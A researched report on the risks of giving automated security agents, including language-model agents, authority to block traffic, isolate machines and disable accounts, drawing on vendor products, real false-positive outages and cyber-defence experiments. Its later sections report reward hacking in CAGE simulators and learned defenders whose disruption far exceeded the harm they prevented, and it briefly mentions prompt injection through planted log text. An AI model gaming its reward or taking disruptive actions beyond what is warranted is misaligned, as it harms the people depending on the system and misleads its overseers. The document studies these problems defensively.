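# Risks of giving defensive security agents authority to change the systems they protect

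## Defensive agents and the changes they can make

A defensive agent is software that watches a computer system for signs of attack and chooses how to respond. Some defensive agents follow fixed rules. Others learned their behaviour by trial and error, usually in simulated networks, and a growing number run on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Many can do more than raise an alarm, such as by blocking traffic, cutting a machine off from the network, disabling a user's account or changing the rules on who can access what. Security staff call these actions containment when they limit an attack in progress. They are also state-changing actions, meaning that they alter the system the agent protects, unlike reading a log or sending a recommendation. An agent that misjudges the situation can therefore harm the staff and customers who depend on that system, and an attacker who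 understands how the agent reacts may be able to provoke this harm on purpose.

### A small company and its network

Fernhollow is an invented company that sells garden tools by mail order and employs about two hundred people. Its business depends on three machines, and it has only one of each. The name server turns names, such as the shop's web address, into the numeric addresses that computers use to find one another. The identity provider checks each staff member's password and phone when they sign in, then confirms who they are to email, the order system and everything else. The payment server takes customers' card payments.

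A firewall stands between Fernhollow's network and the internet. It compares each connection with a list of rules and passes or drops it. A rule can be as simple as dropping everything from one address. An access policy is broader and sets out which accounts and machines may use which resources, and on what conditions. At Fernhollow, for example, only the finance team may open the payment server's settings, and only from a company laptop. The two administrators who maintain these systems use the same network and sign in through the same identity provider as everyone else. The management path is their route into the systems, together with the accounts and services that route relies on.

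Fernhollow's defensive agent can do four things: block an outside address at the firewall, isolate a machine so it no longer exchanges traffic with the others, disable an account at the identity provider, and edit an access policy.

### From detection to response

Software that intervenes in attacks is much older than language models. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined an intrusion detection system as software that automates the search for signs of security incidents. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop the incidents. Many incidents are innocent, as in Radack's example of a user who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine.

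A sensor's place in the network largely determines what it can do. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* distinguishes passive sensors, which are more common and examine a copy of the traffic, from inline sensors, which the real traffic must pass through. An inline sensor can therefore drop a legitimate connection by mistake, whereas a passive sensor's mistake produces a useless alert.

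The distinction between detection and prevention is less firm in practice, because a detection system can have another device block traffic. The networking tutorial *IDS vs IPS* describes a detection system that cannot stop an attack by itself, so it instructs the firewall to block the traffic, which changes the firewall's access list. An organisation that buys a product only for monitoring can therefore end up with software that changes its firewall rules.

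According to Radack, administrators can usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert and choose the form it takes. The guide that Radack's bulletin summarises, NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), is now dated. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it, and noted in 2022 that the comments it had collected no longer fitted the technology or the threats.

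Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces its systems record about their own activity) and deals with anything that looks wrong. The same few kinds of alert recur, so these teams script their responses in playbooks. A playbook might look up an address, open a ticket, and block the address if it appears on a list of known attackers. The software that runs playbooks is called security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR).

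A person chooses every step and branch of a playbook beforehand, whereas a language-model agent works out the steps as it goes. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe the design as a large general-purpose model with memory, searchable stores of information and tools it can call, running in a loop of planning, acting and reviewing the result. Older monitoring, in their account, tests alerts against fixed thresholds on fixed streams of data. An agent can carry context from one event to the next, widen its search from an account to the machines that account has used, and fetch more logs if the first alert seems to warrant it. It can therefore handle cases nobody scripted, but nobody can tell in advance what it will do. Lazer and colleagues accept that behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as systems grow more independent.

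### One alert, from log entry to firewall rule

At 02:14 Fernhollow's identity provider logs a failed sign-in to a finance clerk's account from a foreign IP address. Thirty more follow within two minutes. A detection rule raises an alert at the twentieth failure.

A fixed rule would simply block the address for an hour. A playbook would first look up the address, and might leave an unlisted one for the morning shift. The language-model agent takes more steps. The software around the model, often called a harness, gives it the text of the alert, a standing instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model first requests the account's recent sign-ins. The harness runs the query and returns the results, which show that the clerk normally signs in from the office between nine and five. The model then requests a list of everything else the foreign address has contacted, and the list includes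 several attempts on the payment server. The model concludes that someone is guessing passwords and requests that the address be blocked.

Up to this point nothing at Fernhollow has changed, because the language model's request is only a line of structured text that names a tool and an address. The harness checks whether the agent has permission to use that tool and whether a person must approve it first. If the request passes, a connector with its own credentials translates it into the firewall's format and inserts a new rule above the existing ones. From the next packet on, the firewall drops all traffic from that address, including traffic from any customer who shares it.

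Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026), the post that announced the company's Perception agents, divides much the same path into six layers: signals, context, models, harness, agents and "actuators", the mechanisms that turn decisions into changes. A mistake can enter at any layer, but it reaches the live network only through an actuator. A limit that the organisation enforces at the actuator therefore holds whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker has planted instructions in the logs the model reads (prompt injection).

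### Authority and autonomy

An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take, and its autonomy is how far it may use that authority without a person's approval. The two vary separately, though people often confuse them. An agent with credentials to rewrite every access policy at Fernhollow, but only with an administrator's consent each time, would have great authority and little autonomy. An agent that could block outside addresses for up to an hour without approval, and do nothing else, would have little authority and great autonomy.

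Autonomy forms a ladder. For the foreign address in the example, it looks like this:

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reads the logs and records the alert | Investigates and makes any change |
| Recommending | Proposes a block and gives reasons | Decides, and enters the rule by hand |
| Acting after approval | Prepares the rule and installs it once someone agrees | Approves or refuses each change |
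| Acting alone | Installs the rule at once | Learns of it afterwards and may reverse it |

A person decides on each change both when an agent only recommends it and when the agent makes it after approval. But an agent that acts after approval already has a working connection to the firewall. Only the approval check prevents it from changing the live network on its own, and an administrator can turn that check off with a setting.

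Lazer and colleagues use a different scale, with five levels that run from systems that return fixed outputs for fixed inputs to systems that plan, act and learn continuously. They rate the security risk as minimal at the lowest level and very high at the highest. The scale measures how self-directed the software is but not what it has the authority to change, which is a serious omission for the harms at issue here. A fixed blocking rule at the lowest level can do more damage than an agent at the highest if the rule has the authority to cut off the payment server and the agent has read-only access.

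An organisation can choose a different level for each action. Fernhollow could let its agent block outside addresses alone but require it to ask before disabling an account. Its managers have instead let the agent take all four actions alone. This goes further than the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, which recommends human approval for state-changing actions and limiting autonomous ones to a narrow, preapproved and reversible set.

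### Products that contain threats without a person

Commercial systems already act alone. One example is automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's security suite, Defender. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and contains them while the attack is still running. Its actions resemble Fernhollow's. It can block communication with a suspicious device or disable an account, either in the customer's own directory or in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity provider. A milder measure leaves the account active but prevents its use on machines that Defender protects. Full isolation of a device, still in preview, is temporary and leaves open the connections that investigators need.

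Microsoft says the underlying technology includes graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which it trains and tunes for this purpose. This is quite different from a chatbot reasoning through an alert. Microsoft contrasts the system with SOAR products, where customers write the automatic responses themselves.

Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, and defines confidence as the precision of its detectors. Precision usually means the share of alarms that are correct, so up to one containment in a hundred could still be wrong. Microsoft bases the figure on its own production data and its own classification of which alarms were genuine, and does not report the number of containments. It says security staff can undo every automatic action.

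For each group of devices, customers choose how much Defender may repair without human approval. Attack disruption runs without approval even at the level called "Semi", according to Microsoft's configuration guide. To exempt a whole group from attack disruption, the customer has to select no automated response, which Microsoft discourages for all but a few devices. Microsoft also warns there about other automation on the same network, such as a script that keeps every active employee's account enabled, which could reactivate an account that Defender had just disabled.

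Blackpoint Cyber (2026), which runs a security operations centre for other companies, announced a narrower product in July. Its agent autonomously contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, with human analysts overseeing it. The company claims that containment takes less than two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best, but publishes no rate of wrong containments alongside those speeds. Its marketing is also slightly inconsistent. The press release presents the agent as the first generally available autonomous response capability, without qualification, whereas Blackpoint Cyber's post *The Clock Is Ticking* calls it "our first", which is easier to believe. The two also differ on whether the training data came from nearly a million accounts (the release) or millions (the post).

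CrowdStrike (2026), another large security vendor, presented a workspace in September in which customers build their own agents and choose how much autonomy each workflow has, anywhere from requiring human approval to fully autonomous execution. CrowdStrike cautions that its announcement includes features it has not yet released.

Perception, Microsoft's newer product, mostly has less authority to make changes. Microsoft (2026) announced its general availability in November. Microsoft says one Perception agent can triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Another reconstructs the attack and recommends a response, such as isolating a device, and people approve critical actions. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reported that four "blue team" agents, which investigate and detect, had become generally available along with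 a Recon Agent, while integrations and a feature for shielding vulnerabilities remained in preview.

It is less clear whether the "green team" agents, whose job is to correct weaknesses, make changes themselves. On its product page, Microsoft says in one place that they remediate and harden systems, and in another that they recommend actions. United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* says they "recommend or execute" corrections. A buyer would have to find out, for each action, whether the agent carries it out or only recommends it.

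## False alarms when detection triggers blocking

A false positive is legitimate activity that a detector classifies as an attack. The mistake wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time if the detector can only raise an alert, but if it can block, the mistake disrupts the legitimate user, such as a Fernhollow customer whose card payment fails at the last step. That customer doesn't know a security product caused the failure, and the person who answers Fernhollow's phone may not know either.

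Automatic blocking also removes a check on false alarms. An analyst who has opened fifty worthless alerts of one type stops trusting that type, which makes attacks easier to miss but leaves the network running. An automatic rule keeps blocking legitimate connections, however many false alarms it has already produced.

Some advice that suits a detector reporting to human analysts is unsuitable for one that triggers blocking. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They still advised against tuning it too strictly, because a stricter detector would miss real attacks and analysts could sift the extra alerts. If the same detector controlled a firewall, every extra alert would cause a small outage.

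### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the standard explanation for the developers' surprise. It starts with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is forgetting the base rate, which here is how common the disease is before anyone takes the test.

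For intrusion detection, let *I* stand for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm. The detection rate, P(A|I), is the share of intrusions that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate, P(A|¬I), is the share of legitimate events that set it off. An operator mostly wants to know P(I|A), the share of alarms that are genuine, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

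Suppose Fernhollow's firewall handles a million connections a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and the firewall blocks whatever the detector flags. Each day the firewall correctly blocks about 20 connections (0.99 × 20) and wrongly blocks about 1,000 (0.001 × 999,980). Only about 2% of the blocked connections are hostile, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all connections correctly.

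The table keeps everything the same except the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Wrong blocks a day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% (2 in 100,000) | 20 | 50% |
| 0.00002% (2 in 10 million) | 0.2 | 99% |

Better detection barely helps. A detector that caught all 20 attacks would still be wrong 98% of the time at the 0.1% rate.

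Axelsson's figures are close to these. He imagined a site with a few dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. With perfect detection, about two thirds of the alarms are genuine at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only around 2% are at a rate of 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% reduces the genuine share to 58%. Axelsson assumed that operators would tolerate at most 50% false alarms, a figure he took from studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. That limit doesn't suit automatic blocking, where Fernhollow has to decide how many customers it is willing to lose. If half its alarms were false, it would still turn away about 20 innocent connections a day.

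The argument's weak point is the base rate, which Axelsson assumed rather than measured. A firewall facing the internet today may see far more than 20 hostile connections in a million. If 2,000 of Fernhollow's connections were hostile, two thirds of its blocks would be correct at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate. But much of the added hostile traffic would be crude probing that would have failed without a block, and the thousand wrong blocks would do as much harm as before. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, since faster computers write more records and attacks were unlikely to multiply as quickly. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still had no clear idea what counted as a low false-alarm rate.

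Recent vendor figures do not give a false-positive rate either. Microsoft claims 99% precision for its automatic containment, which corresponds to P(I|A), the probability that an alarm reflects a real intrusion. Nobody can convert that into a false-positive rate without knowing how many legitimate events the detectors examined. The precision may also be lower for a customer that faces fewer attacks than average. To compare such products, a buyer would need to know, for each type of action, how many legitimate events the product judged and how many of those it wrongly acted on.

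### Four outages

The formula describes false alarms that occur at a low, steady rate. The failures that administrators remember came all at once, when a single faulty rule or update made a whole class of ordinary activity look hostile. This can happen even with a product whose average false alarm rate is excellent.

On 10 August 2022, Outlook, Teams and OneDrive stopped connecting at many companies that used Cisco Meraki firewalls running Snort, an open-source intrusion prevention system. Snort compares traffic with signatures, which describe known attacks. Talos, the Cisco group that writes many of these signatures, had just issued rule 1-60381. According to the Snort release notice, the rule covered a flaw in a Windows component that could lead to a denial of service, in which a server stops answering its users. The rule matched legitimate Microsoft traffic, so the firewalls dropped that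 traffic.

Microsoft's incident notice, reproduced in *Outlook Teams OneDrive Outage Windows IIS DOS Attempt* (2022), dates the outage from 10:30 to 18:19 UTC, with up to three more hours for the repair to reach everyone. In a thread on Meraki's forum, *IPS Snort Microsoft Windows IIS denial-of-service attempt*, Nick (2022) dated the first trouble to about 09:30 UTC, and a notice in the same thread listed the outage as resolved at 05:00 GMT the next day. The outage therefore lasted between eight and nearly twenty hours, depending on the source.

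Meraki at first defended the rule, telling customers that Snort was protecting them from a known vulnerability and "operating as intended", according to iTnews' *Meraki firewalls blocked Office365 traffic as attempted intrusion*. Talos withdrew the rule that evening. Its *Snort Subscriber Rules Update 2022-08-10* (2022) cited concerns about false positives and promised a replacement, but the withdrawal left customers without the rule's protection in the meantime. Forum users inferred that the rule fired whenever a program opened encrypted connections too often, as desktop mail programs do all day, but Microsoft and Meraki were both still investigating the cause when they posted their updates.

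The thread also shows how confusing a mass false positive is for the administrators dealing with it. One counted 35,000 blocked events overnight. Another saw thousands and left prevention on because so many blocks might mean a real attack. Several could not run Windows Update, so the block made it harder for them to patch the flaw it guarded against. One advised colleagues to exempt the rule before trying to install Microsoft's patches, but later admitted that the patches did not stop the blocking. Another customer reported that Meraki's support staff had diagnosed a hardware fault and recommended swapping in the spare firewall.

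The evidence for the Fortinet case is weaker. Team-IT (2024), a customer posting on Fortinet's forum, reported that a signature named FG-VD-56112.0day blocked nearly all traffic through its firewall from 19:00 on 3 July 2024 until 05:00 the next morning. About 80% of the company's web domains became unreachable from outside, while the other 20% worked normally even though they pointed to the same address. A second customer reported the same problem starting at 18:33. Manoj Papisetty replied that one version of the signature database appeared to contain an error and that an immediate rollback had fixed it, which is hard to reconcile with Team-IT's ten-hour outage. Customers had no direct way to restore the previous database themselves. One had turned off intrusion prevention altogether and the other had removed every signature rated "high", but Team-IT said neither was much of a solution.

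On 21 April 2010, McAfee updated the file of virus descriptions used by its antivirus program. The update, version 5958, caused the program to misidentify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a and quarantine or delete it. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that machines running one version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection. Some readers described networks with thousands of disabled machines, and some organisations closed until they could repair their machines.

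McAfee's customers managed updates from a central server, which spread the faulty update faster but then could not withdraw it because the broken machines were no longer on the network. In most cases, someone had to go to each computer, start it in safe mode, copy in a fix and restore the missing file. McAfee soon offered a tool for this. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reproduced the company's support article, which warned anyone who saw the detection not to restart before applying the fix.

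In *Follow-up*, Jason (2010) describes attending a session where a McAfee engineer explained the cause of the false alarm to angry customers. A colleague of fifteen years had changed the company's test environment to match a government client's, and nobody changed it back. The tests therefore missed the problem on the affected version of Windows. McAfee also could not quickly recall the file because it had already copied it to many download servers.

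In April 2025, Microsoft locked people out of their accounts while correcting its own mistake. It had discovered on 18 April that it was recording some users' refresh tokens, the short-lived credentials that keep a person signed in without re-entering a password, and it cancelled those tokens as a precaution. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reprinted a statement from Microsoft's support team saying that the cancellation inadvertently generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. Microsoft's Entra ID treated the accounts as risky and blocked them.

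Microsoft dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April. The blocked administrator who wrote the article found the change to his account in his own log at 05:01 UTC on 19 April, and neither he nor Microsoft explained the difference. Only one account in his organisation was affected, though others reported many. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) described widespread lockouts across multiple organisations but gave no official count. Resetting the password restored access. An administrator could also mark the user as safe, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025). Petri attributes the lockouts to a newly installed Microsoft application, but the statement it quotes attributes them to the cancellation procedure. The article also notes that some of the locked-out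 users had no password to leak.

### What operators do about it, and what it costs

The most common precaution is to run a new rule in detect-only mode first, so that it only logs the traffic it would have dropped. After a few days, the operator knows how much ordinary traffic the rule matches. During those days, the attack it describes still gets through and only triggers an alert, which matters more if someone is already using the attack. In August 2022, Microsoft knew of no attacks using the Windows flaw, according to forum users who had read its advisory, so a week in detect-only mode would have carried little risk.

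In May 2019, Microsoft had just fixed a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows service for controlling a computer from elsewhere, when Cisco saw signs that attackers might already be scanning for servers on which they could evade its existing rule. Cisco rushed out four more rules. Its *Root Cause Analysis (RCA) Report* (2019) explains that the new rules rewrote the opening of each Remote Desktop session to prevent this evasion, but also cut off legitimate sessions. Customers opened 72 escalations. Within an hour of the first, Cisco told them to disable the rules. It had a corrected release ready about seven hours after the first escalation.

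Those four rules had passed Cisco's laboratory tests and full pre-release validation without a false positive. Cisco concluded that it had tested too few scenarios, leaving out one common form of sign-in, and that the variety of Remote Desktop programs in use made exhaustive testing difficult. This is the best argument for customers to test each signature on their own traffic, since each has only one network to reproduce and a vendor can't reproduce them all.

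False alarms can depend on local details such as the names an organization gives its computers. Palo Alto Networks' *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026) reports that in May a signature for a flaw in some D-Link routers blocked legitimate traffic at multiple customers. The signature looked for a certain command in the names that computers announce when they join a network, but it did not check where a word began or ended. If the command had been "ping", a Fernhollow computer named "shipping-2" would have set it off. Palo Alto Networks issued a narrower signature the next day. The company did not say how many customers or connections were affected.

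Axelsson (1999) warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that making a signature more general, to catch more variations of an attack, also raises the risk of false alarms. A narrower signature reduces that risk but gives an attacker more room to alter the attack until it no longer matches.

A network goes without new protection while an update is tested locally. After the 2010 disaster, McAfee advised customers to delay each update or try it on a small group of machines first. Jason asked what would happen if everybody delayed. A bad file would then reach everyone later, with its fault still undiscovered. A test group avoids this, but McAfee published new files almost daily and at irregular hours, so somebody had to keep moving them across by hand. Customers asked for an automatic hold of about four hours. Jason did not know how many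 of his organisation's detections came from the newest file alone, so he could not work out how many viruses a four-hour delay would miss.

Operators can also limit how much traffic each block stops. The smallest response is to drop one packet. Dropping the stream stops the rest of that connection, and blocking the address stops everything else that comes from it. Several people in Nick's thread saw the faulty rule firing on addresses that belonged to Amazon's cloud service, and one was reluctant to exempt a rule that seemed to be protecting him from an address with so much traffic. Another pointed out that countless companies rent machines there, so the address probably belonged to a supplier whose service his staff used. An address block would have cut off that supplier completely. An attacker who provoked a block on purpose could also do more damage if it covered the whole address. But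 if operators drop only the stream, an attacker can open another connection at once, perhaps with a technique for which no signature exists.

How long a block lasts matters as much as how many addresses it covers. If each of Fernhollow's thousand wrong blocks a day falls on a different outside address, blocks that expire after an hour shut out about 42 legitimate addresses at any moment. If blocks last a day, the number is 1,000, and if they are never removed, it reaches 30,000 within a month. But shorter blocks also let real attackers back in sooner. That is tolerable for password guessing, because an attacker limited to a few guesses an hour needs a very long time to succeed, but not for an attack that can take over a server with a single request.

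Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the base-rate problem, which means that even a good detector's signal may not make it more likely than not that the user is a hacker. Responding to every signal is then expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course, though a genuine intruder can act freely on the system during the wait.

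When a bad rule has taken the network down, administrators have to choose how much protection to give up. Meraki's customers could switch the whole firewall to detect-only mode, which stopped every rule from blocking traffic, or exempt rule 1-60381 and keep the rest. The exemption was clearly better once they knew which rule was at fault, but one that an administrator added for a single network seemed to apply to all of the organisation's networks.

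### What carries over to language-model agents

The base-rate formula also applies to a language-model agent, because the formula does not depend on how the detector works. The agent usually starts from a better position, though, because it mostly receives alerts that a simpler detector has already raised, rather than raw connections. At Fernhollow it would receive roughly 1,020 alerts a day, of which 2% are genuine. If the model confirmed 99% of the genuine alerts and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones, the firewall would make about 20 correct blocks and 10 wrong ones a day. Two thirds of the blocks would be correct, compared with one in fifty before.

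That calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the first detector's. They may not be, because the model reads an alert that already describes the event as an attack. In April 2025, it would have read an alert that a user's credentials had leaked. The alert came from an identity provider, normally the best authority on the subject. No customer's agent could have inspected the logging fault that caused it, because the fault was inside Microsoft's systems.

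An agent might still have noticed that something was wrong. One Meraki customer explained in 2022 how he knew that the blocks were false: his own machines were connecting to his own services, web browsers worked while desktop programs failed, his other security software had found nothing, and traffic that passed through other makers' equipment was fine. A fixed rule cannot gather such evidence, but an agent with access to the right logs could gather most of it in a minute. It might still draw the wrong conclusion, because its logs would also contain the 35,000 blocked events, which look a great deal like an attack.

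Limits on the scope and duration of blocks remain fully effective with agents, provided that the organisation enforces them at the connector. An agent that can only drop single streams, or block an address for ten minutes, does limited damage per mistake.

Testing in detect-only mode carries over less well to agents built on language models. A signature gives the same result every time it meets the same packet, so a week without false alarms is good evidence about the next week, at least until the traffic changes. A language model can respond differently to two descriptions of the same event, and its supplier may replace it with a new version after the trial. A trial is still worth running, but the operator has to run it for longer and repeat it after each change of model or instructions. If thousands of companies use one supplier's agent, a bad update can reach them all on the same morning,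 as in the McAfee case, which is a reason to give a new version to a small group of machines first.

With a language model agent, administrators would lose the rule number, which is what they would miss most during an outage. In 2022, customers got their email back by exempting rule 1-60381 while leaving thousands of other signatures in force. A language model has no numbered part that produced the bad decision and that an administrator could switch off. Fernhollow's administrators could take away the agent's permission to block addresses, but that would also stop the correct blocks. They could instead forbid it to block Microsoft's addresses, but that would work only if they already understood what the agent was getting wrong.

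## How well autonomous defenders choose their actions

An agent can correctly identify an intrusion and still respond in a way that does more harm than good. Suppose Fernhollow's agent discovers that someone has installed a program on the name server that secretly mines cryptocurrency. The program wastes electricity and slows the server a little. Isolating the server would stop the mining, but it would also halt the business, because the shop, the email and the payment system need the server to find one another. The agent has to weigh the damage from the attack against the damage from its response, and several recent tests measure how well automated defenders do this.

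### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

Most such tests take place in simulators. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) instead used a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines for security exercises. The range had 37 machines running ordinary Windows and Linux software. Programs imitated staff by exchanging emails and opening files on a schedule, while an automated attacker called Lore spent two hours breaking into one machine after another. The defender received new alerts every half minute. Its two possible responses were to power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

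An outside party had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). At each step the defender paid a penalty for every machine *h* that the attacker controlled and for every machine that it had itself taken out of service:

$$r(t)=\sum_{h\ \text{compromised}}\big[C(h)+I(h)\big]+\sum_{h\ \text{off}}A(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h\ \text{blocked}}A(h)$$

The defender had no command to undo either action, so a mistake in the first minute kept losing it points until the end. An office computer had an availability rating of 5, so switching one off by mistake at the start lost the defender about 1,200 points over some 240 steps.

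Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 episodes with four automated defenders. The first did nothing. The second followed a fixed rule of acting on every machine that showed signs of attack. The other two had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one of them with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. Five people experienced in reading logs also tried the task. Lore took the fastest route to the payroll server in its "Guided" mode, while in "Exploratory" mode it roamed and broke into far more machines. The table gives average penalties with the simulated staff at work.

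| Defender | Guided: breaches | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: breaches | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
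| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every agent. The learned agent trained without false alerts was the best at stopping Lore but had the worst total score. It prevented about 1,450 points of harm from breaches and caused 11,770 points of disruption, about eight times as much. Against the Exploratory attacker, there was more harm to prevent, and the agent trained with false alerts scored better than doing nothing, though its results varied enormously from run to run.

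Much of the disruption came from false alerts produced by ordinary work. Without the simulated staff, the fixed rule's disruption penalty against the Guided attacker fell by more than half, to 3,790. The five people caused about a fifth as much disruption as the best agent, but against the Guided attacker they did no better than doing nothing. With so few people, the averages are rough.

These rankings depend on the prices. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that breaches would have to cost roughly 30% more before any agent was worth using against the Guided attacker. That estimate fits the runs without simulated staff, but with the staff present, the averages in the table imply that breaches would have to cost about 3.4 times as much.

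The availability ratings also ignore how machines depend on one another. A name server, a domain controller (which checks everyone's logins) and a single office computer are all rated 5, although losing either of the first two could stop everybody's work. The simulated staff had no deadlines or customers, and Lore did not try to provoke the defender into harmful actions. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that automated agents may give attackers something new to exploit, and say their approach is still far from practical use.

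### Commands that failed or backfired

Their appendix of mishaps is as useful as the scores. The agents assumed that every command worked, but some never ran, for instance because the monitoring system's queue was full. When a shutdown command failed this way, the agent removed the machine from its picture of the network while the machine was still running, possibly under the attacker's control. Nyberg and colleagues suggest querying the network for confirmation, but this can't easily confirm a shutdown, because a machine whose monitoring has failed is as unresponsive as one that is off.

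The first version of the blocking command cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the part that collected its alerts, so the agent couldn't see what happened on a machine after blocking it. Another early command deleted user accounts. Lore mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and deleting that account broke the machine. The simulated staff could originally switch computers on, as real staff can, and they kept restarting the ones that the defender had shut down. The team removed that ability, which made the experiment cleaner but less realistic.

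For a while, a fault in Lore meant that it made few attacks. The team credited the defenders with stopping it, and discovered its mistake only when the do-nothing agent did just as well. An organisation that judges its agent by how few attacks succeed could make the same mistake in a month when few are attempted.

### The price of disruption in the CAGE challenges

Researchers who train defenders by trial and error have to assign a number to disruption, because the agent learns only from its score. The best-known example is CAGE, a series of public challenges. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), entrants build a "blue" agent that defends a simulated network against "red" attackers. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) describes the scoring in the second challenge, CAGE 2. In each turn the defender loses 0.1 points for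 a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, the most important machine. The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a machine to a clean state, a penalty that represents the inconvenience to the machine's user.

These numbers effectively set a policy for when to restore a machine. An attacker on a user's machine loses the defender 0.1 points a turn, so restoring it improves the score only if the attacker would otherwise have stayed for more than ten turns. For a server, the threshold is one turn. Nobody measured how much work a restoration interrupts, and the penalty for restoring is the same at any time of day.

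In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained one set of agents with the standard CAGE 2 penalties and another with a simpler reward. The simpler reward gave one point for each turn in which no machine was compromised and the attacker had not left the users' part of the network. Against the agents trained with the standard penalties, attackers gained administrator rights about 8 times per episode in the operational part of the network and 22 times in the enterprise part. Against those trained with the simpler reward, the figures were 0.3 and 1.3. The agents with the simpler reward also restored machines less often, although their reward did not penalise restoring.

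With the simple reward, however, attackers disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward, which deducted ten points for each disruption. Bates and colleagues consider the agents trained with the simple reward much better aligned with the aims of network security, and most of their measures support this. But a company like Fernhollow, which cannot trade without its payment server, might prefer agents trained with the standard reward.

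If a reward includes no penalty for disruption, constant disruption can also be the best strategy. In the simpler of Bates and colleagues' two simulators, the attacker strikes in 90% of turns and never fails. When the attacker moves first, the best possible defence still leaves an average of 0.9 machines compromised during each turn, because the defender has to undo every break-in afterwards. An ideal defender that could only scan and restore would therefore restore a machine in nine turns out of ten, and anyone trying to work on those machines would get nothing done.

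*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns about reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high score without defending anything. Errors in the simulator can encourage this. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that in CAGE 2 only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty, so an agent had less reason to prevent the rest.

CAGE 4 penalizes disruption more directly. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes simulated users who work across the network and occasionally fall for a phishing message. Defenders lose points when these users cannot reach what they need. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited this scoring and found a deduction missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Defenders also lose one point for every restoration they order. This deduction made up 41.4% of the total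 penalty for KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers usually use for comparison. It also accounted for 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from the other, H-MARL Expert, which scored better.

A restoration takes five turns in CAGE 4. The simulator silently discards any new command to an agent that is still busy, but still penalizes the defender if that command was a restoration. H-MARL Expert normally checks whether it is busy before acting. When Rice and colleagues turned that check off, its penalty rose from 136 to 282, even though it carried out the same actions on the simulated network.

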